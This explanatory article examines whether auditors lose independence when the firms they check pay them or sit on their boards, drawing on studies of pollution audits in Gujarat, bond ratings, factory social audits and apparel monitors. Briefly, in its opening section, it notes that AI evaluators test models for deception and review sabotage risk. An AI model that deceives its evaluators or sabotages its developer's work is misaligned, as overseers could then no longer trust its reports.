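# Do audit bodies lose independence when the firms they check are members?

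## Audit bodies, the firms they check, and what independence means

An audit body is an organisation that checks firms against a standard and reports what it finds. Some audit bodies send their own inspectors, and others accredit and direct outside inspectors. Examples include factory monitors, product-testing laboratories and groups that test AI models. Many take money from the companies they check, admit them as members, or give them seats on the board. Some monitors forbid all of these ties, while others hold that they could not work without them because the companies have the money and control access to their sites.

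### The three parties to an audit

Every audit involves a firm, an auditor and a public. The auditor gathers evidence about the firm's accounts, product or site and reaches a finding. The public is everyone who relies on that finding and cannot easily check it themselves, such as investors, shoppers, workers and governments.

Auditors exist because firms know more about themselves than outsiders do. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) reviews the economic version of this argument. Investors often cannot tell honest managers from dishonest ones. A costly audit by a credible auditor can signal that the managers are honest, or limit what dishonest managers can hide. So a firm may have its own reasons to want an auditor whom outsiders trust. But the Cohen Commission, a 1970s inquiry into auditors' responsibilities that the paper cites, described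 the buyer of an audit as the corporation's management. Auditors therefore sell their service to the people they examine, while those who rely on the result usually pay nothing for it directly.

In supply chains, the company that joins the audit body is often the buyer, such as a clothing brand or an electronics company, while the firm being audited is its supplier, such as a factory, a mine or a labour contractor. A check of working conditions at the supplier's site is called a social audit. A rule that kept only audited firms off the board would still allow buyers to sit on it, so some monitors apply a members-excluded rule that keeps out buyers too.

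Auditing is less settled for AI developers. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. Evaluators test whether a model can do things such as write working code for a cyberattack. They also look for tendencies such as deception and try to break the model's safeguards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation, which measures what a system or company does, from verification, which confirms or refutes a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Several of them work for evaluators, so they are writing partly about their own field. They found that, as of December 2025, evaluators spent most of their effort on models and comparatively little on how developers govern themselves. Among the exceptions was METR, a research non-profit, which had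 reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

### First-, second- and third-party audits

People in the inspection business classify audits by the auditor's relation to what is being audited. The definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish jointly. In a first-party audit, the firm checks itself. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest as a user, typically a customer, checks the firm. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the firm that provides the product or service and has no user interest in that product or service.

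Hiring an outsider does not by itself change an audit's class. A consultant who runs an internal audit for a firm and under its control is still doing a first-party audit. An outside company that inspects a factory for the purchaser and under the purchaser's control is doing a second-party audit; ISO/IEC give supply-chain audits as their example. A brand that hires and controls the inspectors who check its supplier has therefore commissioned a second-party audit, even if its annual report calls it something else.

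ISO/IEC also put regulators who protect consumers in the second-party class, though, on the ground that they represent users, so the label is not in itself a criticism. A customer's interests roughly match the public's when the customer wants to know whether a boiler will explode, but may not when the customer wants cheap shirts and no scandal.

### Auditors and the bodies that oversee them

An auditor checks firms, and an accreditation body decides whether auditors are competent to do that work. An audit programme often also has a scheme owner, which writes and maintains its rules. A single organisation can do more than one of these jobs.

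In US financial auditing, accounting firms audit companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the accounting firms. Congress created the board through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. According to PCAOB's *A Return to Roots*, Congress handed the board "the drafting pen for audit standards" and told it to protect investors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Accreditation bodies must themselves undergo peer review before they sign the mutual recognition agreement of ILAC, a global association of accreditation bodies.

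A firm can have a tie to one of these layers and none to the others. A company with a seat on an accreditation body's board may never meet the inspector who visits its plant, but it may still vote on what inspectors look for and who may become one. ISO/IEC reserve the word "member" for those who take part in developing, revising or approving a scheme's rules, and call those who work under the rules without a say in them "participants". Many organisations use "member" for anyone who has joined, but independence depends on whether joining brings votes or board seats.

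### What independence means

Most academic work on the subject starts from a definition that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo published in 1981. She defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions of audit quality. In symbols:

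$$P(\text{discover and report}) = P(\text{discover}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{discover})$$

This definition covers audit quality, and independence is only one part of that. The chance of discovering a breach depends on skill, effort and access. Independence most clearly affects the chance that an auditor who has found a breach will report it. For example, a skilled auditor who is afraid of the client may find a problem but not report it.

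An invented example shows why both terms matter. Suppose an auditor discovers 80% of breaches and reports 90% of those, so the public hears of 72% of all breaches. If fear of losing the client cuts the reporting rate to 50%, the public hears of 40%. Now suppose the auditor still reports 90% of what it finds, but the firm closes half its sites to inspection and discovery drops to 40%. The public then hears of 36%, slightly less than when the auditor was afraid. A test of independence that measured only the auditor's honesty would not detect any of this second loss.

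DeAngelo also explained why an auditor might fear losing a client, and Simunic and Stein set out her reasoning. She assumed that an audit costs most in its first year, because the auditor has to learn the client's business. Rival auditors therefore bid below cost for the first year and expect to earn the money back later. For example, if the first year costs 100 and each later year costs 80, an auditor might bid 80 for the first year and then charge 90 a year, recovering the loss of 20 over the next two years (leaving out interest and profit). If the client leaves after the first year, the auditor loses 20. This gives the client bargaining power and makes the auditor want to please it.

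DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients create an opposing incentive. An auditor caught covering up for one client may lose the rest, so a large audit firm has more to lose by cheating than a small one. She treated those other clients as a kind of bond that the auditor forfeits if it misbehaves. Simunic and Stein objected in 1986 that nobody had shown that auditors face a significant learning curve, and they found the connection between the size of this bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague. DeAngelo's argument identifies an incentive but does not establish how large it is or how often auditors act on it.

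Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact when nobody influences their judgement. They are independent in appearance when they have no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt that judgement. An auditor can have either kind without the other. One who owns shares in a company may still judge it fairly, while one with no visible ties may favour it in the hope of getting a job there.

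Rules about independence are mostly rules about ties, because outsiders can see an auditor's ties but not how it reached its judgement. The appearance of independence matters for more than public relations. DeAngelo's probability is one "as the market assesses it", and an audit that nobody believes is of little use to the firm or the public, however honest the auditor was.

ISO/IEC make a similar distinction in different words. They call objectivity about the outcome "impartiality" and reserve "independence" for freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Impartiality in this sense is close to independence in fact. Independence in the ISO/IEC sense depends on who controls whom, which an outsider has a better chance of checking.

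### How ISO/IEC 17020 grades inspection bodies

ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for inspection bodies, which examine things such as lifts, vehicles and pressure vessels. It requires all of them to be impartial but allows different grades of independence. CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) identifies this distinction as a key change in the latest edition.

The 2012 edition had three grades. A Type A body had no involvement with the kind of item it inspected. A Type B body was an in-house inspectorate that served only its parent organisation. A Type C body could design, make or use such items and still inspect them for others. In March 2026 ISO (2026) replaced the three grades with two, Type A and Type non-A, to reduce ambiguity. Inspection bodies have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, and INAB, the Irish accreditation body, gives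 March 2029 as the final deadline. Until then both sets of grades are in use.

The *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) by NATA, the Australian accreditation body, details the new requirements. A Type A body must be independent of the parties involved. Neither the body nor its staff may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or similar competing items, and the body may not belong to a legal entity that does. Such an entity also may not influence the outcome of an inspection through shared owners, shared board appointees, a common chain of management or a contract that gives it control. A body that fails any of these tests is Type non-A. It must keep inspection separate from its other work, and the same person may not both make and inspect an item unless the scheme explicitly allows it.

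NATA explains that "parties involved" now includes purchasers and regulators as well as the makers of the item. In a supply chain, an inspection body controlled by the buyer, like one controlled by the factory, is therefore not Type A.

Type A status excludes only certain risks to impartiality, according to ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), and the body must identify and control the rest, as any other inspection body must. A body must also meet the core Type A rules in full, so an inspector who helps to make lifts cannot become Type A by adding safeguards and has to stop making lifts. In some trades, nearly everyone competent to inspect also works in the trade. For these, ILAC pointed to Type C as the alternative, which has the same requirements for competence and impartiality. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's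 accreditation bodies, advised in 2014 that power over a firm, such as the power to impose fines, does not prevent a government inspectorate from being Type A.

The grades leave two gaps. First, the Type A list covers manufacture, ownership, purchase and control, but it does not ban fees from the firm under inspection. The standard does forbid paying inspectors in a way that influences results, but an inspection body can obey that rule and still need the client's business next year. Second, an industry can end up choosing how independent its own inspectors must be. European Accreditation (2016) advised that the owner of a certification scheme decides which type of inspection body the scheme requires, and under ISO/IEC's definitions a scheme owner can be a trade association.

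### Four ties between an audit body and a firm

Four different ties tend to run together in arguments about independence:

- Membership with votes, which gives the firm a say in how the audit body governs itself.
- Funding, meaning money for the body's general upkeep, whether dues, grants or a levy.
- A client fee, which the audited firm pays to an auditor it has chosen.
- Dependence for access, where the auditor can see what it needs to see only if the firm agrees.

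Membership and funding often come together, but each can exist alone. A public boiler inspectorate with a legal right to enter any factory could be funded by taxes, while the law gives boiler-makers a third of the seats on its board. The makers would then have membership with votes and no other tie. If they lost those seats and a compulsory levy on all boiler-makers replaced the taxes, the only tie would be funding. That tie would be weak, because no single firm could threaten to stop paying.

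Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, is an example of the client-fee model. Manufacturers choose to pay for certification, and Brundage and colleagues observe that this works where people avoid products that lack a trusted mark. Buying a test does not in itself give a manufacturer a vote in how the laboratory runs. The laboratory also needs little goodwill from manufacturers to obtain products that are on sale in shops, such as toasters.

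Outside testers cannot buy an unreleased AI model, so they need its developer to give them access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, so they do not rely on developers for fees or votes. They have tested models before release, and developers fixed safety problems that the testers found. But as of December 2025, participation was voluntary, so a developer could refuse access. Some private evaluators depend on the same developers for money as well as access.

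### Where a tie can act

A firm with one of these ties can use it at five points in an audit. Influence over the standard, the choice of auditor, or the scope and access mostly lowers the chance that anyone discovers a breach. Influence over the finding or its publication lowers the chance that the public learns of a breach that has been discovered.

1. The standard. Someone decides what counts as a breach. Firms with votes in a scheme can do this openly and by the rules, and no inspector ever has to bend. In AI testing, where agreed criteria barely exist, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures of success, because otherwise they may end up validating whatever approach the company has already picked.

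2. The choice of auditor. A firm that picks its own auditor can shop for a lenient one. It need not put pressure on anybody, since auditors who want the work can guess what sort of auditor gets hired.

3. Scope and access. A firm may limit which sites, systems, documents and staff the auditor sees, and for how long. An evaluator who has three weeks with a model through its ordinary public interface might truthfully report no evidence that it reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, an audit of that depth could not detect a system that the developer never disclosed, or any deliberate concealment. They also propose a remedy borrowed from financial auditing: where a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference.

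4. The finding. Auditors commonly show the firm a draft, and there are good reasons for this, since auditors make factual mistakes and firms deserve a chance to correct them. The same meeting is an opportunity to soften a conclusion. A contract can forbid payment by result and still leave the auditor believing that next year's work, or continued access, depends on a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues would keep the company's objections on record, and in the final report where appropriate, so that readers can see what the company asked for and what the auditor did about it.

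5. Publication. A finding that stays in a drawer does nothing for the public. Under ISO/IEC 17020 secrecy is the default: an inspection body must treat what it learns as confidential unless the client has published it or agreed to its release, or the law or a contract provides otherwise. When the client is the manufacturer, even a Type A inspector may need the manufacturer's consent to publish. Delay can also be the audit body's own choice. The Worker Rights Consortium, or WRC, which monitors factories that make university-branded clothing and keeps the clothing companies off its board and out of its funding, still generally gives them a chance to fix violations before it issues a public report.

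## Whether auditors paid by the audited firm report less

A firm that pays a client fee chooses its auditor and can switch to another the next year. Critics argue that this leads auditors to report less than they find, or to look less hard. Economists and psychologists explain the problem differently, and their explanations support different remedies. A few researchers have measured how reports change when someone else pays the auditor.

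### The auditor's incentive

Suppose an auditor has found a breach and cares only about money. Softening the finding pays when

$$p_L \times V > p_C \times F$$

Here $p_L$ is the chance that the auditor loses the client by reporting honestly, $V$ is what the client is worth to the auditor, $p_C$ is the chance that someone catches the auditor softening a report, and $F$ is the penalty.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest report carries a 40% chance of losing a client worth $1.2 million, for an expected cost of $480,000. Softening the finding carries a 5% chance of detection and a $5 million penalty, for an expected cost of $250,000. The auditor can therefore expect to be $230,000 better off by softening the finding. The penalty is more than four times the client's value, but it fails to deter because the auditor will probably escape it. The chance of detection would have to rise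 to 9.6% for the two expected costs to be equal.

Each reform in the table below changes only one number, except the last, which changes none. These figures are also invented.

| Reform | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of softening | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $480,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| An outside body picks the auditor, and the chance of losing the client falls to 5% | $60,000 | $250,000 | No |
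| A ban on selling the client other services cuts its value to $500,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | No |
| Re-checks raise the chance of detection to 20% | $480,000 | $1,000,000 | No |
| A regulator doubles the penalty | $480,000 | $500,000 | No, but only just |
| A common fund pays the fee, but the firm still picks the auditor | $480,000 | $250,000 | Yes |

In the last row, a common fund stops the firm from withholding this year's fee, but the firm can still choose a different auditor next year, and the fund will then pay that one. Most of the pressure on the auditor in this model comes from the firm's power to choose, which is why some reformers want an outside body to assign rating agencies to bonds, or auditors to AI developers.

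Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite earlier research in which auditors were laxer when they faced more competitors or had lucrative opportunities to sell the client other services. More competitors make it easier for the client to leave, and extra services make the client worth more to the auditor.

The penalty is harder to estimate because it includes the other clients the auditor stands to lose. These clients are DeAngelo's bond, and they deter underreporting if they want an auditor whom outsiders believe. If they mostly want an easy pass, the auditor has a reason to report less, because a reputation for leniency will attract them.

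The model also covers only what an auditor does after finding a breach, but an auditor who expects trouble from a bad finding can avoid it by not looking for breaches.

### Bias without dishonesty

The auditor in the inequality knows the truth and calculates whether to hide it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that the many auditors who would sincerely deny doing this may still be biased. Their "moral seduction theory" holds that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. They also offer a theory of why such conflicts are so widespread among the big accounting firms.

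An auditor may have to judge whether a client's customer will ever pay an old debt. The client's managers think the customer will, and they show the auditor a friendly email from the customer. An auditor who wants to agree with them may accept the email at face value, but would have asked far more questions about an unfriendly one. Nobody has lied, and the auditor could defend the decision under oath.

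MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of the accounting profession's difficulties to the fact that audited organisations hire, pay and fire their auditors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants acknowledged this pressure in its code of ethics but maintained that auditors could be independent enough for users to rely on them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgments, in private as well as in public, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The researchers inferred that participants believed their own biased assessments. The study does not measure how many working auditors are biased or by how much.

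If the psychologists are right, some of the reforms in the table are less effective than they look. An auditor who sincerely believes a softened finding does not expect to be caught, so doubling the penalty achieves little. Removing the tie that makes the auditor want to agree with the firm should still help.

Disclosure may not help much either. In a 2002 article, as summarised by the accountant James R. Martin, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that investors cannot accurately adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest, and that disclosing it could even increase the auditor's bias. They also doubted that stricter accounting standards would solve the problem, since even a little ambiguity allows bias.

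In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied to a critic, Nelson, who on their account wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. They argued that doing nothing was riskier than reform. But Nelson's request for data was reasonable, because it is hard to prove that an auditor has softened a finding without a second measurement of whatever the auditor examined.

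### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues obtained that second measurement in Gujarat for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required pollution audits of its dirtier plants since 1996. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

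The scheme had formal safeguards. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors could not have taken all the readings at the going price. This suggests that much of the failure came from auditors not discovering what they should have reported, since an auditor who has agreed on the result beforehand has no reason to pay a laboratory.

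The researchers and the regulator changed the system for some plants and not others. They drew up a provisional list of 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and picked half at random for the new system. They then removed plants that turned out not to qualify for audits, which left 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old ones. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, the new rules worked as follows:

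- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant, so they were not competing for the same clients.
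- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered surprise re-checks at plants under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within that limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, where it passes without looking implausibly low.

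Under the old system, re-checks found 56% of readings across all the pollutants within the legal limits, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of auditors' particle readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. This suggests that the new system's results did not arise only because honest firms volunteered for it while dishonest ones stayed away.

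This is good evidence that the auditors were responding to incentives, as the inequality predicts. It is weaker evidence against unconscious bias, because an auditor who writes down a number without taking a measurement almost certainly knows it, while one who estimates the value of a doubtful debt can more easily deceive themselves.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed emissions and found that average pollution at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. When the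 researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from a truthful audit. When inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

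### What made the difference in Gujarat

The experiment does not isolate the effect of who pays. Every plant in the new system received central payment as part of a package of changes, and the sample was too small to test them separately. In terms of the inequality, random assignment removed the risk of losing the client for an honest report, and re-checks raised the chance of detection. The higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the organisers dropped them, and the bonus in the second year rewarded accuracy directly.

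Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform also depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, they would have kept looking for lenient ones even with a central pool paying, and re-checks would have been a weak remedy because a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business. Without re-checks, an auditor could have pocketed the higher fee or shared it with the plant. At the old price, randomly assigned auditors could not have afforded the laboratory work.

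Two pieces of evidence suggest that checking the auditors and rewarding accuracy accounted for some of the improvement in reporting, whoever paid the basic fee. First, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the comparison plants, just when the accuracy bonus began. However, every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at once, so this comparison was not randomized. Second, among plants still under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent surprise re-check of one of their clients. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

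The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment did not test a compulsory levy on the plants. It was also too short to show whether auditors and plants would find a way round the new rules. For example, Duflo and colleagues note that the people doing the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

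They are also cautious about applying their results to other industries. A pollution auditor can start work at an unfamiliar plant with little preparation, while a financial auditor may need a long time to learn a company's books. They suggest that assignments in fields like financial auditing might need to last longer than a year. Longer assignments would spread out the start-up cost that worried DeAngelo, but would also give the auditor and the client more time to get comfortable with each other.

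### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Today the large agencies mostly charge the issuer, the company borrowing the money. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. For about four years, the same bond could therefore have one rating paid for by the issuer and another paid for by investors.

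Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's before and after S&P began charging bond issuers. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A general improvement in bond quality is an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings and left the gap unchanged.

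S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where the conflict of interest was larger, either because the issuer was likely to pay a higher fee or because its credit was weaker and it had more to gain. This makes other explanations less likely. If S&P had simply become more generous in 1974, it would probably have raised ratings for all issuers.

In a summary for a general audience, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category in a sample of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. This is equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate that issuers paid by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The effect was modest, and much less serious than the wholesale invention of readings in Gujarat.

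Later comparisons of rating agencies had similar results. Jiang and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage-backed securities, and Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency that charges issuers with one that charges investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

However, S&P could have been too harsh while investors were paying, so the higher ratings after the switch may have been more accurate. Checking this would require comparing the ratings with what later happened to the bonds.

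The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the issuer-pays model in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). It points out that better-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008, and concludes that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives do. But this evidence mainly concerns the order of the ratings. An agency could rank every bond correctly and still rate them all one grade too high, and investors who relied on the grades would underestimate their risk.

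Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, compared ratings with defaults, although he studied the length of the relationship between a firm and its rating agency, not who paid. Firms that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but they did not default less often. The advantage was larger for firms with more reason to pressure the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, since they demanded a discount on these firms' bonds. The better ratings look more like leniency than like the result of an agency getting to know good borrowers.

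Making investors pay does not guarantee accuracy either. In the draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) examined Egan-Jones, a rating agency that charges investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors, such as those that must hold more capital against riskier bonds, want both high yields and good ratings, so an agency that depends on them has a reason to rate high-yield bonds favorably. Fazeli concludes that rules which attach consequences to ratings create pressure to inflate them, whoever pays.

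Having investors pay instead of issuers replaces one customer's interests with another's, which helps only if the new customer wants the truth. A pension fund deciding whether to buy a bond presumably does, but a fund manager looking for a loophole in the capital rules does not.

Regulators have also tried changing when issuers pay rating agencies. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the agencies that required upfront payment, according to Duflo and colleagues. An issuer that has already paid cannot withhold the fee because it dislikes the grade, but it can still consider that grade when choosing an agency for its next rating.

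### Who pays for social audits

The buyer, rather than the factory, may pay for a factory audit. Short and colleagues obtained records from one of the world's largest social auditing companies, which asked not to be named. They analysed 16,795 audits carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. About seven in ten of the audits took place in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. The auditors checked for violations of buyers' codes on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and fire safety, and recorded an average of 6.5 per audit.

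Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations, or about 0.6 fewer per audit, when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer paid. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself at different times, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the result. They also adjusted for other factors, including the number of auditors and how many times the audit company had audited the factory before. The gap stayed between roughly 6% and 9% when they left out various groups of audits.

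Payment was not the main subject of the research. Short and colleagues included it as a control variable, something to hold constant while they studied the auditors themselves. They found that:

- Teams recorded 4% fewer violations if at least one member had audited the factory before.
- All-female teams recorded about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more.
- Better-trained teams recorded more. Each extra course that the most highly trained member had taken went with about 0.14 more violations.
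- Teams with longer-serving auditors recorded more violations, although the benefit of extra years tailed off.

The payment gap was about as large as the difference that four training courses made, so a brand concerned about who pays its auditors has similar reason to look at their training. The result for returning auditors fits the psychologists' account, since familiarity can make people less critical without changing who pays them. But the result could also arise because returning auditors keep checking the same things and miss new problems, as Short and colleagues suggest, or because managers have learned how to handle them.

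In nearly all cases, the buyer decided which factories to audit and whether the factory would have to pay. Suppliers that paid had usually not looked for a lenient auditor, as a client choosing its own auditor could. The study is therefore closer than the Gujarat one to a test of payment alone, which may help explain why the difference was fairly small.

The study still cannot show for certain that who paid affected what auditors reported. Nobody re-checked the factories, so the true number of violations is unknown. Short and colleagues' interviews with people in the business indicated that buyers did not decide who paid based on a supplier's record or attitude. But different buyers can use the same factory, and a buyer that makes its suppliers pay may also care less about violations and want a less demanding audit. The researchers adjusted for the buyer's home country but not for individual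 buyers, so this remains a possible explanation. They said they could not rule out hidden differences of this kind and called for randomised experiments.

The three main studies all found more favourable reports when the audited firm paid. The Gujarat experiment has the strongest evidence that the reports were false, but it changed many things at once. The studies of ratings and factories better isolate the effect of payment, but neither can show directly that the more favourable reports were wrong. Client fees probably tend to make auditors more lenient, and the size of the effect probably depends heavily on who chooses the auditor and whether anyone checks the work.

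### Fees and membership

None of this research measures the effect of voting membership. In Gujarat, the researchers counted false readings against pollution limits set by law, and the plants did not vote on those limits. In the social audits, buyers had imposed the codes on the factories by contract.

The closest evidence on a tie other than a fee concerns ownership of a credit rating agency. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied Moody's after it sold shares to the public in 2000. Two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these two had important stakes more favourably than S&P did. The difference was greater where the stakes were larger or had been held longer. These companies shared an owner with Moody's but did not own it themselves.

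This suggests that a tie at the top of an organisation can affect individual findings, even when that tie is not a fee from the firm being examined. An audit body's board may work differently. A company with one of 15 seats has much less power than a shareholder with a large stake, and it receives no share of the profits. Other seats may also belong to competitors who would be happy to see it fail an audit.

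A member with votes can also help write the standard, which an ordinary client cannot do. Duflo and colleagues had to consider a similar possibility when they saw so many readings just below the legal limit. The readings could have been accurate if plants were cleaning up only as much as the law required, or if industry had influenced the regulator to set the limit where plants could just meet it. The re-checks ruled out both explanations for the clustering, because the true readings were widely scattered and many were far above the limit.

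If the second explanation had been correct, the re-checks would have agreed with the auditors because every reading would have been accurate. Every plant would have passed, and the problem would have been the limit itself. Re-checking an auditor's work cannot detect this kind of influence. It is better to compare audit bodies that have different boards, looking at what their standards require as well as what their inspectors report.

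## Two apparel monitors, one with companies on its board and one without

Two American non-profits, the Fair Labor Association (FLA) and the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), allow a rough comparison of this kind. Both check conditions in clothing factories. Universities belong to both because they do not want the sweatshirts and caps they sell under their names to be made in sweatshops. The companies that make these goods under licence from a university are its licensees. Brands such as Nike and adidas hold six of the FLA's 19 board seats and supply much of its income, while the WRC bars licensees from its board and takes no money from them.

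### How the two bodies began

In August 1996, after a run of scandals over child and forced labour in clothing factories, President Bill Clinton brought brands, unions and human rights groups together to agree on standards. The group presented a plan in 1997, and the Fair Labor Association (FLA) followed in 1999, according to its 25th-anniversary history, *Building a fair labor future* (2024).

The labour scholar Mark Anner describes the talks in more detail in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (2012). The unions and several of the human rights groups wanted a living wage, public factory locations, a strict cap on working hours, and monitoring free of corporate influence. By his account, the brands replied that other companies would refuse to join on those terms.

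The two sides also argued over freedom of association, the right of workers to form independent unions, bargain collectively and strike. The brands first resisted putting it in the code because nobody could enforce it in countries such as China. They eventually agreed to include it, but when the unions proposed warning governments that denied the right, the brands threatened to leave and the proposal failed. The brands then reached a deal with a smaller group of more moderate organisations. The unions denounced the deal and walked out, along with several other groups. Anner takes much of this from an article by Alan Howard, who tells it from the union side.

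Unions that had left the talks then backed the WRC, together with student activists and other campaigners. The WRC started in 2000, and by 2008 it had 174 member colleges and universities and the FLA had 205, according to *Monitoring Factories Around the Globe* (Carroll and Chang, 2008), which describes the history between the two organisations as tumultuous.

### Votes and money at the FLA

The Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association Charter Document* (1999) gave six board seats to industry, six to labour and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and one to universities, and added a chair. Universities later gained five more seats. The *Board of Directors* page of the Fair Labor Association (FLA) lists staff of adidas, Nike, lululemon, Fanatics, SanMar and Patagonia in the company seats. The labour and civil society seats include a Turkish union, Öz İplik-İş, and a Pakistani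 federation of textile workers, so Anner's 2012 criticism that the FLA had no unions on its board is now out of date.

The voting rules matter as much as the number of seats. Under the Fair Labor Association (FLA)'s *Charter Document* (2021), ordinary decisions need more than half of the whole board, including the chair. Company directors have six of the 19 votes, so the others can outvote them. The board decides by this majority on the budget, members' dues and whether a company meets the FLA's standards. It can also place a company under special review, during which the company may not claim to meet those standards.

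Bigger decisions need two-thirds of each of the three groups, and the chair has no vote. These decisions include changing the code or the share of factories that monitors must visit, appointing or removing the president, and expelling a company. Three directors from any one group, whether companies, universities, or labour and civil society, can block a decision even if the other 15 voting directors support it. Companies therefore have limited power to stop a finding against one of them, but a great deal of power over the rules that monitors apply.

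The company directors have not always used their power to keep the FLA's rules weak. In 2014 the FLA added to its code a right to pay that meets workers' basic needs, which would have needed the support of at least four of the six company directors. In 2019 it required members to publish lists of their factories, more than 20 years after the unions had asked for factory locations to be made public.

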